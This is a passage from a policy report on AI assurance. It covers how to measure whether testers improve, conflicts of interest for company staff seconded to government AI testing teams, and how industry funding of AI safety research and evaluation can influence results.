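Joint exercises also offer an unusual chance to measure skill. If two institutes test the same agent and reach different conclusions, they can review the results together to work out why. An inexperienced institute could compare its judgements with those of an experienced one, then repeat the comparison a year later to see whether it has improved.

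### The programmes compared

The table shows where the programmes stood at the start of December 2026. A programme with a large budget and many participants can still have no evidence in the last column.

| Programme | What the funders announced | What has started | What it has released | Before-and-after evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge, UK | Over £465,000 | Four projects, all finished | Two software toolkits, a framework for universities and research findings | None reported |
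| AI Assurance Innovation Fund, UK | £11 million | The Centre for AI Measurement, possibly with the fund's money | No grants to assurance firms announced | None reported |
| Centre for AI Measurement, UK | £10.5 million over four years | A call for evidence and early work on test methods | Too early to judge | Not in its published targets |
| AI assurance consortium, UK | Five products in its first year | Work on the code, the skills framework and information access | No finished products announced | Too early to judge |
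| Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox, Singapore | Tests of real applications by specialist firms | 17 organisations in the pilot and 13 pairs in the latest group | Case studies and testing guidelines | Not among its stated aims |
| Joint testing of AI agents, international | Shared methods for testing agents | Three joint exercises, the third of them on agents | Published methods and findings | Not among its stated aims |

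### How could a programme show that testers had improved?

One option is to have a new tester and an expert assess the same system and see how often they agree. For example, both might review 100 answers from a hospital's chatbot, 20 of which the expert judges unsafe. They would then review a different set of answers after the new tester has had six months of training.

Like overall accuracy in the mammography example, simple agreement can be misleading. A tester who approves everything will agree with the expert 80% of the time without any skill at all. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

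*kappa* = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance. If each person flags 20 of the 100 answers at random, they will both flag about 4 and both approve about 64, so the agreement expected by chance is 68%. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

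| New tester | Unsafe answers that both flag | Safe answers that both approve | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 66 | 72% | 0.13 |
| After training | 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0 |

The tester who approves everything has a higher simple agreement score than the one who is about to start training. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, puts them in the right order. The same correction would make the 90% agreement between clinicians and the cardiac arrest model easier to interpret.

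Agreement with an expert isn't enough, though, because the expert can be wrong. The new tester may also pick up the expert's blind spots, which would increase their agreement without making the chatbot any safer. As with a KTP, an evaluation should therefore include systems with planted faults, without telling either person what the faults are. It should also count false alarms, since a tester who flags everything will find every fault.

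The Singapore pilot suggests that, if experts are essential for designing tests, an evaluation must also require people to devise tests, not only mark the answers to a finished one. It could give each tester an unfamiliar chatbot, a description of the hospital and three days to find as many serious problems as possible. This would be closer to the real job, where testers have to decide for themselves what to ask about, such as portable scanners.

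The organisers would also need a comparison group, as they would for a KTP, and could draw one from the many unsuccessful applicants. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had 75 submissions for four places. In a similar scheme with more places, the organisers could choose winners by lottery from all the applications good enough to fund, then give the same tests to the winners and losers of the lottery. Unlike the matching in the KTP evaluation, a lottery would also balance the two groups' ambition.

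Four winning teams would be far too few for such a study. Suppose the organisers expect training to raise the average share of planted faults that a tester finds from 50% to 65%, and individual scores typically vary by about 20 percentage points. They would need about 28 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more if several testers came from the same firm, since colleagues tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. A single round of a small programme might not have enough testers, but the Singapore Sandbox could combine several groups of participants.

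The organisers have to test people before the programme begins, so it is too late to do this for the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Centre for AI Measurement is eight months into a four-year contract and hasn't announced which companies it will support, so it could still test their staff before its support begins and again before the contract ends in 2030.

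## Can someone on loan from a company judge that company fairly?

Even a skilled tester may go easy on a company that employs her. US law bars federal officials from judging their own employer's product, the most obvious conflict, but does less to prevent subtler ones. The quantitative evidence comes from patents, banking and accounting, not AI assurance. Patent examiners favoured law firms that later hired them, but the prospect of a job in industry may have made some financial regulators stricter.

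Take the engineer whose company makes an X-ray model and lends her to a government testing team for a year. She could bring four kinds of trouble:

- She has a stake in the company's shares, so a bad test result would cost her money.
- She expects to go back, or hopes that a rival will hire her, and doesn't want to upset the people who will decide.
- She has learned to think about X-ray models the way her company does, so she may miss the faults that its developers missed.
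- She knows the company's secrets when she arrives and the testing team's secrets when she leaves.

A remedy for one source of bias may do nothing for the others. If someone on loan gives up her shares in the company, for example, she will still trust the training methods she helped to develop there.

### What US law forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a federal criminal law, bars an official from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular government matter that will affect her own financial interests or those of certain people with whom she has ties (Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, 1994). The text of the section, which is on the ethics website of NIH, the US medical research agency, covers advice, recommendations and investigations as well as decisions. It also treats the financial interests of her employer, and of any organisation with which she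 is negotiating a job or has already arranged one, as if they were her own.

The law allows exceptions. According to the copy of the statute at Justia, a legal publisher, the official who appoints her can decide in writing that her interest is too small to be a problem, but only in advance and after she has disclosed it in full.

Section 208 limits what she can work on, and section 209 bars anyone except the government from paying her for her government work. Both she and the company could face a fine or prison for breaking section 209.

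### Why the Justice Department lets secondees keep their stock

Technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive, or "vest", in instalments as long as the employee stays with the company. Managers who join the US Tech Force on unpaid leave are still employees, so their stock can keep vesting while they work for the government, which looks a lot like outside pay.

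OPM asked the Justice Department whether it was. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), dated 3 March, the department's lawyers concluded that the arrangement generally doesn't break section 209. They looked for "an intentional, direct link" between the stock and the government work, and weighed six factors:

- how much business the company does with the agency
- whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf
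- whether the company says it is paying for government service
- whether the circumstances point to some other motive
- whether people outside government get the same payments
- whether the company decides the payments on grounds unrelated to government service

The lawyers applied these factors to an imaginary employee with stock in a large listed company. The company awarded the stock in December 2024, before anyone discussed a government job, and it vests every quarter for three years. The employee would receive the same shares on the same dates whether they spent the year working or on parental leave. The lawyers therefore saw the stock as a reward for past work and a reason to stay with the company. They drew on their 2022 opinion about a government employee on leave from Stanford University, who could keep a discounted mortgage because Stanford let everyone on approved leave do so.

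OPM told the lawyers to assume that Tech Force members would stay out of any matter affecting their companies, so their opinion does not address whether that would work. The lawyers considered fairly junior people on separate technology projects, with no say over policy, but not top executives or employees of start-ups. They also warned that new stock awarded during government service could break the law, and advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary awards. A company that pays for health insurance during government leave, but not during comparable leave for another job, might also break the law.

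Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, notes that the opinion binds the whole executive branch, and expects OPM to create more exchange programmes beyond the Tech Force that rely on it.

The argument about motive is legally sound, but it offers little reassurance that a secondee will test her company impartially. If companies award stock to keep valuable employees loyal, a secondee whose stock is still vesting has a reason to stay loyal to the company while she works for the government.

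### The engineer with $400,000 of stock

Suppose the engineer joins a US federal agency with $400,000 of unvested stock, due in eight equal quarterly instalments. If the share price doesn't change, she will receive $200,000 of it during her year in government. Tech Force salaries range from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, so she could receive at least as much from her stock that year as from her government salary.

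She can probably keep it under section 209, provided that her company awarded it in the normal way before considering her for the job.

Then her manager at the agency asks her to review the company's X-ray model. Section 208 requires her to refuse. If a bad review in her first week knocked 5% off the share price, she would lose $20,000. But she would have to refuse even if she had no stock, because she is still formally an employee and the company's financial interests count as hers. Resigning wouldn't help if the company had promised to take her back. In theory she could ask for an exception, but the official who appointed her would have to decide that her $400,000 in stock, at least two years' government pay, was too little to matter.

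A request to review a rival's model is harder. If only three companies sell this kind of model, a failed review could send the rival's customers to her employer. The more direct and predictable that effect is, the more likely Section 208 is to apply. If she has to avoid "any matter affecting" her company, as OPM's assumption implies, she may have very little X-ray work left.

She might instead do general research on how to test X-ray models, which may fall outside section 208. But she could still shape the tests around what her company's model does well, perhaps without meaning to. Recusal, or stepping aside from a matter, is therefore easiest in a field with many companies. A testing team loses much more to recusal in a field like frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the people worth borrowing.

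### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The best evidence comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018). The office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each technical group, so an examiner who wants to please a firm can't pick out the firm's best applications.

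Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 75 to 79 grants per 100 applications instead of 67. The lowest estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions on these firms with the same examiner's other decisions, and allowing for differences between firms. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 14 extra grants per 100 applications.

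An examiner might simply admire a firm's work, approve its applications for that reason and later apply for a job there. Several of the findings are hard to explain this way:

- Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. The increase was 6.2–11%.
- The effect averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
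- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the universities they had attended, which is where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the examiners were approving weaker inventions.

A patent examiner may favour a company without any secret deal, because she does not want to annoy someone she is about to ask for a job. A secondee has a similar motive, probably a stronger one if she already knows which company she will return to. But patent examiners usually decide alone, and busy supervisors approve most of their decisions without much checking. A testing team whose members check each other's work would have fewer opportunities to do favours.

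*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found signs that officials think about future employers long before they leave. Senior US federal employees whose basic pay is above a certain threshold can't contact their former agency on official matters for a year after leaving. Using payroll data on 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, the paper found suspiciously many people paid just below the threshold in 35 agencies. It estimates that 31% of regulators in these agencies were holding their pay down, at an average cost of $11,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, was exempt until 2013, and pay there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

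Those 35 agencies also imposed fewer and less costly rules, which could be a sign of leniency. But these agencies differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the clusters in the pay data.

### Do career prospects ever make officials stricter?

An official could also impress future employers by being tough. A bank may want to hire someone who understands the rules well enough to catch the bank breaking them, and a regulator who helps make the rules complicated can earn more for this knowledge. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) calls this "regulatory schooling".

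One study used about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators over about 25 years. More of them moved to industry in places and periods with many serious enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have moved when their agencies were being strict. The study also cites research in which state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to leave for the private sector. Kalmenovitz and colleagues mention a study of the SEC in which aggressive trial lawyers were more likely to find jobs in industry.

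Lucca and colleagues call their own test naïve to some extent, which is fair. CVs don't show how an individual regulator treated a particular bank. Banks in trouble with their regulators may also hire more former regulators for help, whether or not those hires had been strict.

The patent and banking results could both be right. A law firm knows which examiner granted or refused each of its patents, so it can return a favour. A bank that wants help with complicated rules has more reason to value skill. In AI testing, someone who hopes to be hired by any good developer might try to become known for finding serious faults, but a secondee with a job waiting at one company has less to gain from embarrassing that company. The people in these studies did not test AI, so this is only a guess about which result would carry over.

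### Would stricter rules keep good people out?

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock "would have been a no-go" there. He thinks the real danger lies in section 208, which the Justice Department took for granted. Until the secondees' duties are clear, nobody knows how easily they can avoid their employers' business. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who may still be "beholden to an outside employer". Both spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

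Kupor replies that almost anyone the government might recruit from the private sector has deferred pay of this kind. He says making recruits give it up would be "unworkable" and rearranging it would be complicated. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes a similar warning from President Kennedy, who said in 1961 that ethics laws could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting qualified people.

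Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the effect of one such obstacle, the one-year ban on contacting a former agency. They estimated that abolishing it would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and make regulators 1.3% more lenient. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of another version of the research, puts the increase in leniency at almost 3% but also reports that recruitment would hardly change. Tightening the ban would reduce the supply of recruits by about 0.14%.

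These estimates suggest that conflict rules don't always deter many people. But giving up $400,000 is a much bigger sacrifice than not contacting one agency for a year, and an average across the federal workforce may not apply to AI engineers. Kupor is probably right that few of them would give up so much stock for a year in government. That is a good reason to let the engineer keep her stock, but it doesn't justify letting her judge her employer's model.

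A company could also give her the shares early so that she can sell them before she starts. The Office of Legal Counsel approved one such arrangement in 2002, partly because the company had done the same for other former employees for different reasons, such as dividing property in a divorce. An early payment offered only to people entering government would be riskier under section 209.

### What if she has no stake at all?

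A study of accountants at the SEC suggests that a conflict can remain even without money or a job offer. Some SEC staff used to work for big accounting firms and now check financial statements that those firms audited. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that a former Deloitte accountant, for example, is less likely to spot an error if Deloitte was the auditor, even with no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the firm.

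The reviewers may trust their old colleagues too much, or they may have learned the same methods and miss the same problems. Either could happen in AI testing. If the X-ray company always averages its results over all patients, its engineer may not think to look separately at patients scanned on portable machines.

The bias fades as reviewers gain several years of experience at the SEC. This helps an agency that hires permanent staff from industry, but a secondee who stays for a year or two may leave before the bias has faded much.

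### Accountants who advised on tax law and then went back

A company can also gain from what its secondee learns, even if she makes every decision fairly. In 2013 a committee of British MPs criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law and then selling advice on the same law. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, called this a ridiculous conflict of interest and said, "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching" (UK Parliament, *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance*, 2013). The committee was slightly more cautious and said it had seen "what look like cases" of this.

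MPs singled out Jonathan Bridges of KPMG, who had helped the Treasury design the patent box (a tax break for profits from patents) and then returned to advising companies. He denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*.

The firms said that their secondees gave technical advice and did not make policy. Deloitte's head of tax policy said there had never been a conflict of interest. Ernst & Young told International Accounting Bulletin that experts like its own helped the tax authority, HMRC, avoid unintended consequences. The government had a practical reason to want this help, because the four firms had 250 specialists in how multinationals price transactions between their own subsidiaries, and HMRC had 65.

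HMRC's head of business tax, Jim Harra, said secondees were few and worked under close direction from senior officials. But Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’* also quotes him as saying, "Clearly, they do go back out with some expertise".

The weakness in the firms' defence, as Harra's remark shows, is that a secondee who never makes a decision can still learn which parts of a law its drafters are unsure about. However, the MPs' evidence shows only that there was an opportunity to misuse this knowledge, but not how often anyone did so or how much tax it cost. The firms' clients may also have learned how to follow the law, which HMRC said it was happy with.

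An engineer on loan to an AI testing team also may not be free to share what she knows about her company, because she may have signed the same kind of non-disclosure terms as a professor with a joint post. If she tells the team about her company's faults anyway, her company and others may stop lending people.

### Which remedies deal with which risks?

The table gives a rough judgement, based on the evidence above, of how well each remedy would work.

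| Remedy | Financial stake | Wish to return or be hired | Habits of thought | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal from matters affecting the employer | Good, if the rule covers rivals too | Good for the present employer, weak for others she may want to join | Prevents bias only in those matters | Weak, unless she also can't see the files |
| Divestment (giving up the stock) | Good | Weak, because her job is still waiting | None | None |
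| Cooling-off period before she can assess the company | Weak, if she keeps her stock | Weak, if she still plans to return | Good if it lasts for years | Some, as the company's secrets go out of date |
| Cooling-off period after she leaves | None | Some, by making a favour less useful to her | None | Some, but she may still advise colleagues |
| Public register of interests | Helps outsiders to spot it | Helps if she has to list job offers | Shows where she used to work | None |
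| Borrowing only from universities | Usually good, though academics can own shares | Some, as she may still want a job in industry | Replaces a company's habits with a university's | Good for test secrets, if she has no company ties |

The National Science Foundation already uses a version of several of these. It has rules on rotators' own applications and those of their recent collaborators. Kolympiris and colleagues describe further restrictions on rotators when they apply for money elsewhere, and some rules that continue after they leave. These are sensible protections against rotators using their position to fund themselves or their friends. They did not stop rotators' colleagues from winning more NSF money after the rotators returned, because they don't prevent rotators from explaining to colleagues how the agency works.

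An AI testing team would therefore need to do more than recuse the engineer from assessing her company. It could keep her away from the archived scans it uses for tests and replace any she has seen before it next assesses the company. Or it could avoid much of the problem by placing her on a different team. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that a company with unusually close ties to an agency might choose not to send employees there, though it doesn't think the law requires this.

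Cooling-off periods are popular, but Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) note in *Conflicted Regulators* that there is little empirical research on them. Their length also varies a lot. The American Accounting Association stops its members from reviewing work from a former institution for five years, according to *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business. Kubic thinks a cooling-off period of more than one year could improve reviews at the SEC, while Toynbee notes that the agency might not have enough staff to manage it. A five-year period would be useless for a one-year secondee, who would leave before it ended.

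The one-year ban on contacting a former agency covers only messages meant to influence that agency, so the engineer could go back to her company and tell colleagues what to write. The ban probably wouldn't apply to her at all if she were on the pay grade OPM proposed for the Tech Force, which is below the threshold. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against treating their results as a case for longer bans. The examiners who left for law firms seemed to be good at their jobs when they weren't dealing with a possible employer, and the patents they granted received 6–9% more citations overall.

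A public register would cost little and could support the other remedies. A useful register for AISI or any other testing body would list each secondee's home employer, stock holdings, any agreement to return, and the companies whose models she can't assess. A hospital could then check that nobody from the vendor had worked on the X-ray model's review, but it still couldn't tell whether a reviewer shared the vendor's blind spots.

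Borrowing staff only from universities deals with more of the risks than any other single remedy, but it would exclude people who have built and tested the most capable models. A lecturer may also work part-time for a company or hope to, so the testing team would have to ask about her outside work as well as her university post. Even a lecturer with no such ties may hesitate to criticise a company that funds her department's research.

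## What happens when the companies being tested help to pay?

A company can influence the research it pays for even if every result is reported honestly, because it may help decide what gets tested, who sees the model and when the findings are published. In medicine, sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. Studies of AI research have counted ties to companies, but offer little evidence on whether those ties change the conclusions. The best evidence for a remedy comes from India, where pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

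### How can money matter if nobody lies?

A company that helps pay for testing can influence which questions get studied, even if the laboratory reports every result accurately. Suppose a university laboratory tests X-ray models and gets 40% of its budget from a company that makes one. The company may gladly fund a study of how tired radiologists misread the model's alerts but show no interest in a study of how well the model reads images from portable scanners. Both questions are worth studying, but only the second is likely to embarrass the company, because it could expose a weakness in the model.

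*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the American tobacco industry funded research on a large scale. In 1986 the industry's research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of tobacco on health.

Control over access gives a company a second kind of influence. The company might let the laboratory run the finished X-ray model but not see the training data. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers that share confidential information with outside assessors can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Even a right to review the draft for 60 days could delay publication until after the hospital has signed its contract.

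A company can also mislead people by publishing only its best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. The best of many scores is partly luck. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best of *N* attempts will on average be

*average score* + σ√(2 ln *N*)

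This approximation is too high when *N* is small. For 20 attempts, the true gain is about 1.9σ. If σ is two percentage points, the best of 20 equally good X-ray models will look nearly four points better than it is, even though every test was fair.

Finally, the laboratory needs the company to renew its grant. Imperial Tobacco used to fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, it withheld the money after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Most sponsors never need to withhold money, because a laboratory that would lose 40% of its budget can see the risk of offending them.

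### Paying for improvement and paying for a verdict

A company that pays for tests before it releases a model usually wants the tester to find faults, because they are cheaper to fix then. If it is paying for a report to show the hospital, it wants the tester to find very few. It can also hire a different tester next year. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls the resulting risk "evaluator capture" and compares it to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings.

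Kim and colleagues want assurance both to improve a system and to give the public reason to trust it, but these two kinds of work are easy to mix up. An assurer who recommends a fix and later assesses the model is partly judging their own advice. A vendor might also commission a private test to improve its model, then quote only the favorable results to customers.

A KTP is much better suited to improving a model than to judging it independently. If a large X-ray company hosted an associate to test its own model, it would pay about half the project's cost, supervise her day to day and quite possibly offer her a job at the end. She would have good reason to find faults that the company wanted to fix. But a hospital shouldn't treat her report as an independent verdict, even though public money pays the other half.

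### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and several governments and charities. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs the fund, reported that Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, so AISI runs the fund with money from companies whose models it exists to test.

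AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its researchers helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a panel that excluded those researchers then assessed the proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant did not influence the selection process but paid for more of the projects that had already been through it. This is plausible, because OpenAI joined after the deadline for applications.

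Anthropic backed the Alignment Project from the start. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI's announcement of the winners mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but doesn't say whether any company scored proposals.

The fund also has advisers who UK AISI says will guide its "direction and research focus". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that one of them, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants, so conflicts of interest don't only involve companies. AISI said it would consider conflicts when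 assessing applications, and nothing suggests that any adviser helped to choose a winner. A published list of who stepped aside from which decisions would show whether any adviser with a conflict took part.

The grants pay for general research, in fields from economics to learning theory, rather than verdicts on particular models. The companies' money is therefore more likely to affect which questions researchers study than whether a model passes a test. For example, a fund that depends on developers might favor work on training safer models over research that could show a model shouldn't be released. There is no evidence that this has happened.

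Renewal may matter more in future. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Meta's fellows in government

Meta has paid for AI specialists to work inside the British government. It gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million for the Open-Source AI Fellowship, which places them in DSIT's Incubator for AI for 12 months from January 2026. The UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* says that government departments identify the problems the fellows work on. TechInformed reported that the first priorities were road repairs and secured networks. One fellow, Shan Luo of King’s College London, joined a group whose work includes models that analyse images and video for local authorities.

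The fellows build tools and don't test Meta's models, so Meta isn't paying for its own evaluation. But Meta benefits if civil servants get used to its technology. The government's announcement named Meta's Llama as an example of the open-source models that fellows would use. Meta (2025) argues that open-source AI lets the government develop its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas companies. That is a real advantage, but the argument also favours the kind of model Meta was offering. If the same department later has to compare Llama with a rival, people who haven't built their tools on either should do the testing.

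| Scheme | What companies pay | Who chooses the projects | How a company could still have influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTP | Usually a quarter to a half of the cost | The business and the university propose a project, and Innovate UK's assessors decide | It helps to define the problem and supervises the associate |
| Alignment Project | Cash and computing power, alongside governments and charities | Reviewers and a panel that AISI organises, though funders may also score proposals | Through its scores, the advisers or the terms of publication |
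| Open-Source AI Fellowship | $1 million from Meta | Government departments identify the problems | Fellows may get used to its models |

### How many AI academics take company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the 267 permanent or tenure-track computer science professors who did research at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding history they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58%), and it rose to 32 out of 33 when past jobs and funding for graduate study were also counted.

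The paper's figures also give 58% for all AI professors (48 out of 83), so the ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than their colleagues. This weakens the common claim that the 58% is a sign that companies target AI's critics. The numbers are small and cover four elite universities, and a single grant many years earlier was enough to count. The study didn't test whether the money had changed anyone's conclusions.

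*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funding. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may pick better researchers or give them more computing power, so the citation gap doesn't show that the money made the papers more influential. The data also end before most of the generative AI boom.

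Estimates of how common conflicts of interest are depend heavily on the definition used. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict in one in three papers on language processing, whereas Gnewuch and colleagues found company funding in only 11% of papers in that field. They counted only funding that a paper acknowledged, which misses authors who work for a company.

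### More than half of the ties stay hidden

Readers can allow for a company's influence only if they know about it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They defined "recently" as within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules, which is three to five years.

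The researchers found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Academic editors with ties had handled about a third of the papers for which they could identify an editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

These results are about social media, not AI testing. The most common tie was also joint work, such as having written a paper with a Meta employee three years ago, which is a much weaker tie than a grant. But the researchers probably missed many grants. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in public records.

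Disclosure is also incomplete in writing on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to an influential article on how to regulate AI whose 17 authors included five with undisclosed ties to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

Some researchers now disclose much more. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist that covers free computing power and access to models as well as cash. This is sensible for AI testing, where early access to a model can be worth more than a grant. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research organisation RAND gave peer reviewers the authors' full list of interests and made them responsible for checking whether the methods or recommendations favoured anyone on it. Medical journals have a similar standard, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, under which authors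 should report what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial.

### Do sponsored studies reach different conclusions?

In medicine, companies often help pay for studies of their own products. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, examined 48 studies and found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely to report benefits and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. A 2017 update with 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, reached much the same result, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports.

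The most relevant comparison for co-funded schemes comes from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 (92%) of the 303 trials that industry funded alone, and in 85 (80%) of the 106 trials with a mixture of industry and other funding. The difference may be because sharing the cost reduces bias, or because companies pay the whole cost when they are most confident of success.

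A company can get a favorable result without inventing data, by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or measuring the outcome most likely to improve. A company selling AI that reads X-rays could similarly compare its model with an old rival on scans from new machines. But industry-funded trials don't always report clearly better results. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found positive main results in 47% of industry-funded hand surgery trials and 37% of unfunded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

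For AI, the closest evidence is about who does the testing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 published evaluations of 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye. Only 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and seven products had no published evaluation. Hospitals buying these products have to rely mostly on studies that the seller paid for or helped to write. The figures don't show whether the independent studies were less favourable.

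Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the worry that companies steer attention away from their own products, but it could also mean that they fund people who already study users. In AI assurance, the equivalent would be plenty of research on how hospitals misuse X-ray models and very little on the models' faults.

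### Could outsiders test the best models without company help?

A ban on company support would also have drawbacks. OpenAI says that alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Abdalla and Abdalla, who are much more suspicious of company money, agree that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. Academics who want to do good therefore have to accept a conflict of interest. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer a law that forces companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

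Some testing is cheap and needs no permission. The research for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* cost about $70 in access fees, which a Swiss public grant covered. An ordinary customer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions and publish the answers. But only the company can show a tester the training data, the model's internal workings or an unreleased version.

Replacing company grants with public money would therefore solve only part of the problem. If the government paid the X-ray laboratory's whole budget, the laboratory would no longer fear losing the company's grant, but the company could still refuse to share its training data. Public bodies need to negotiate access, or require it by law, separately from funding. Otherwise, a tester who takes no money from a company may still go easy on it to keep access to its models.

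### Keeping the sponsor at a distance

Pooling money from many sources helps because no single company pays for a particular project. It works less well if one company provides a large share of the pool, since the fund's managers will want that company to renew. OpenAI provides a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, enough that its departure would hurt the project. A public body could reduce this risk by collecting several years of funding in advance, or by charging a levy to every company that sells a certain kind of model.

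When a public body selects the projects, the choice of research question is protected from company influence, provided that companies don't also score the proposals. The Alignment Project could easily strengthen this protection by letting funders comment only on whether a project is technically possible.

Researchers should also know before they start whether they can publish. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that any restrictions would be set "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funder and the type of project. A KTP, by contrast, requires the university to publish. A good contract might give a company 30 days to point out confidential information but no right to block publication of the rest. These protections are sensible, but no study cited here has tested whether they make research on AI more honest.

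### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors?

One safeguard does have strong experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

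- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

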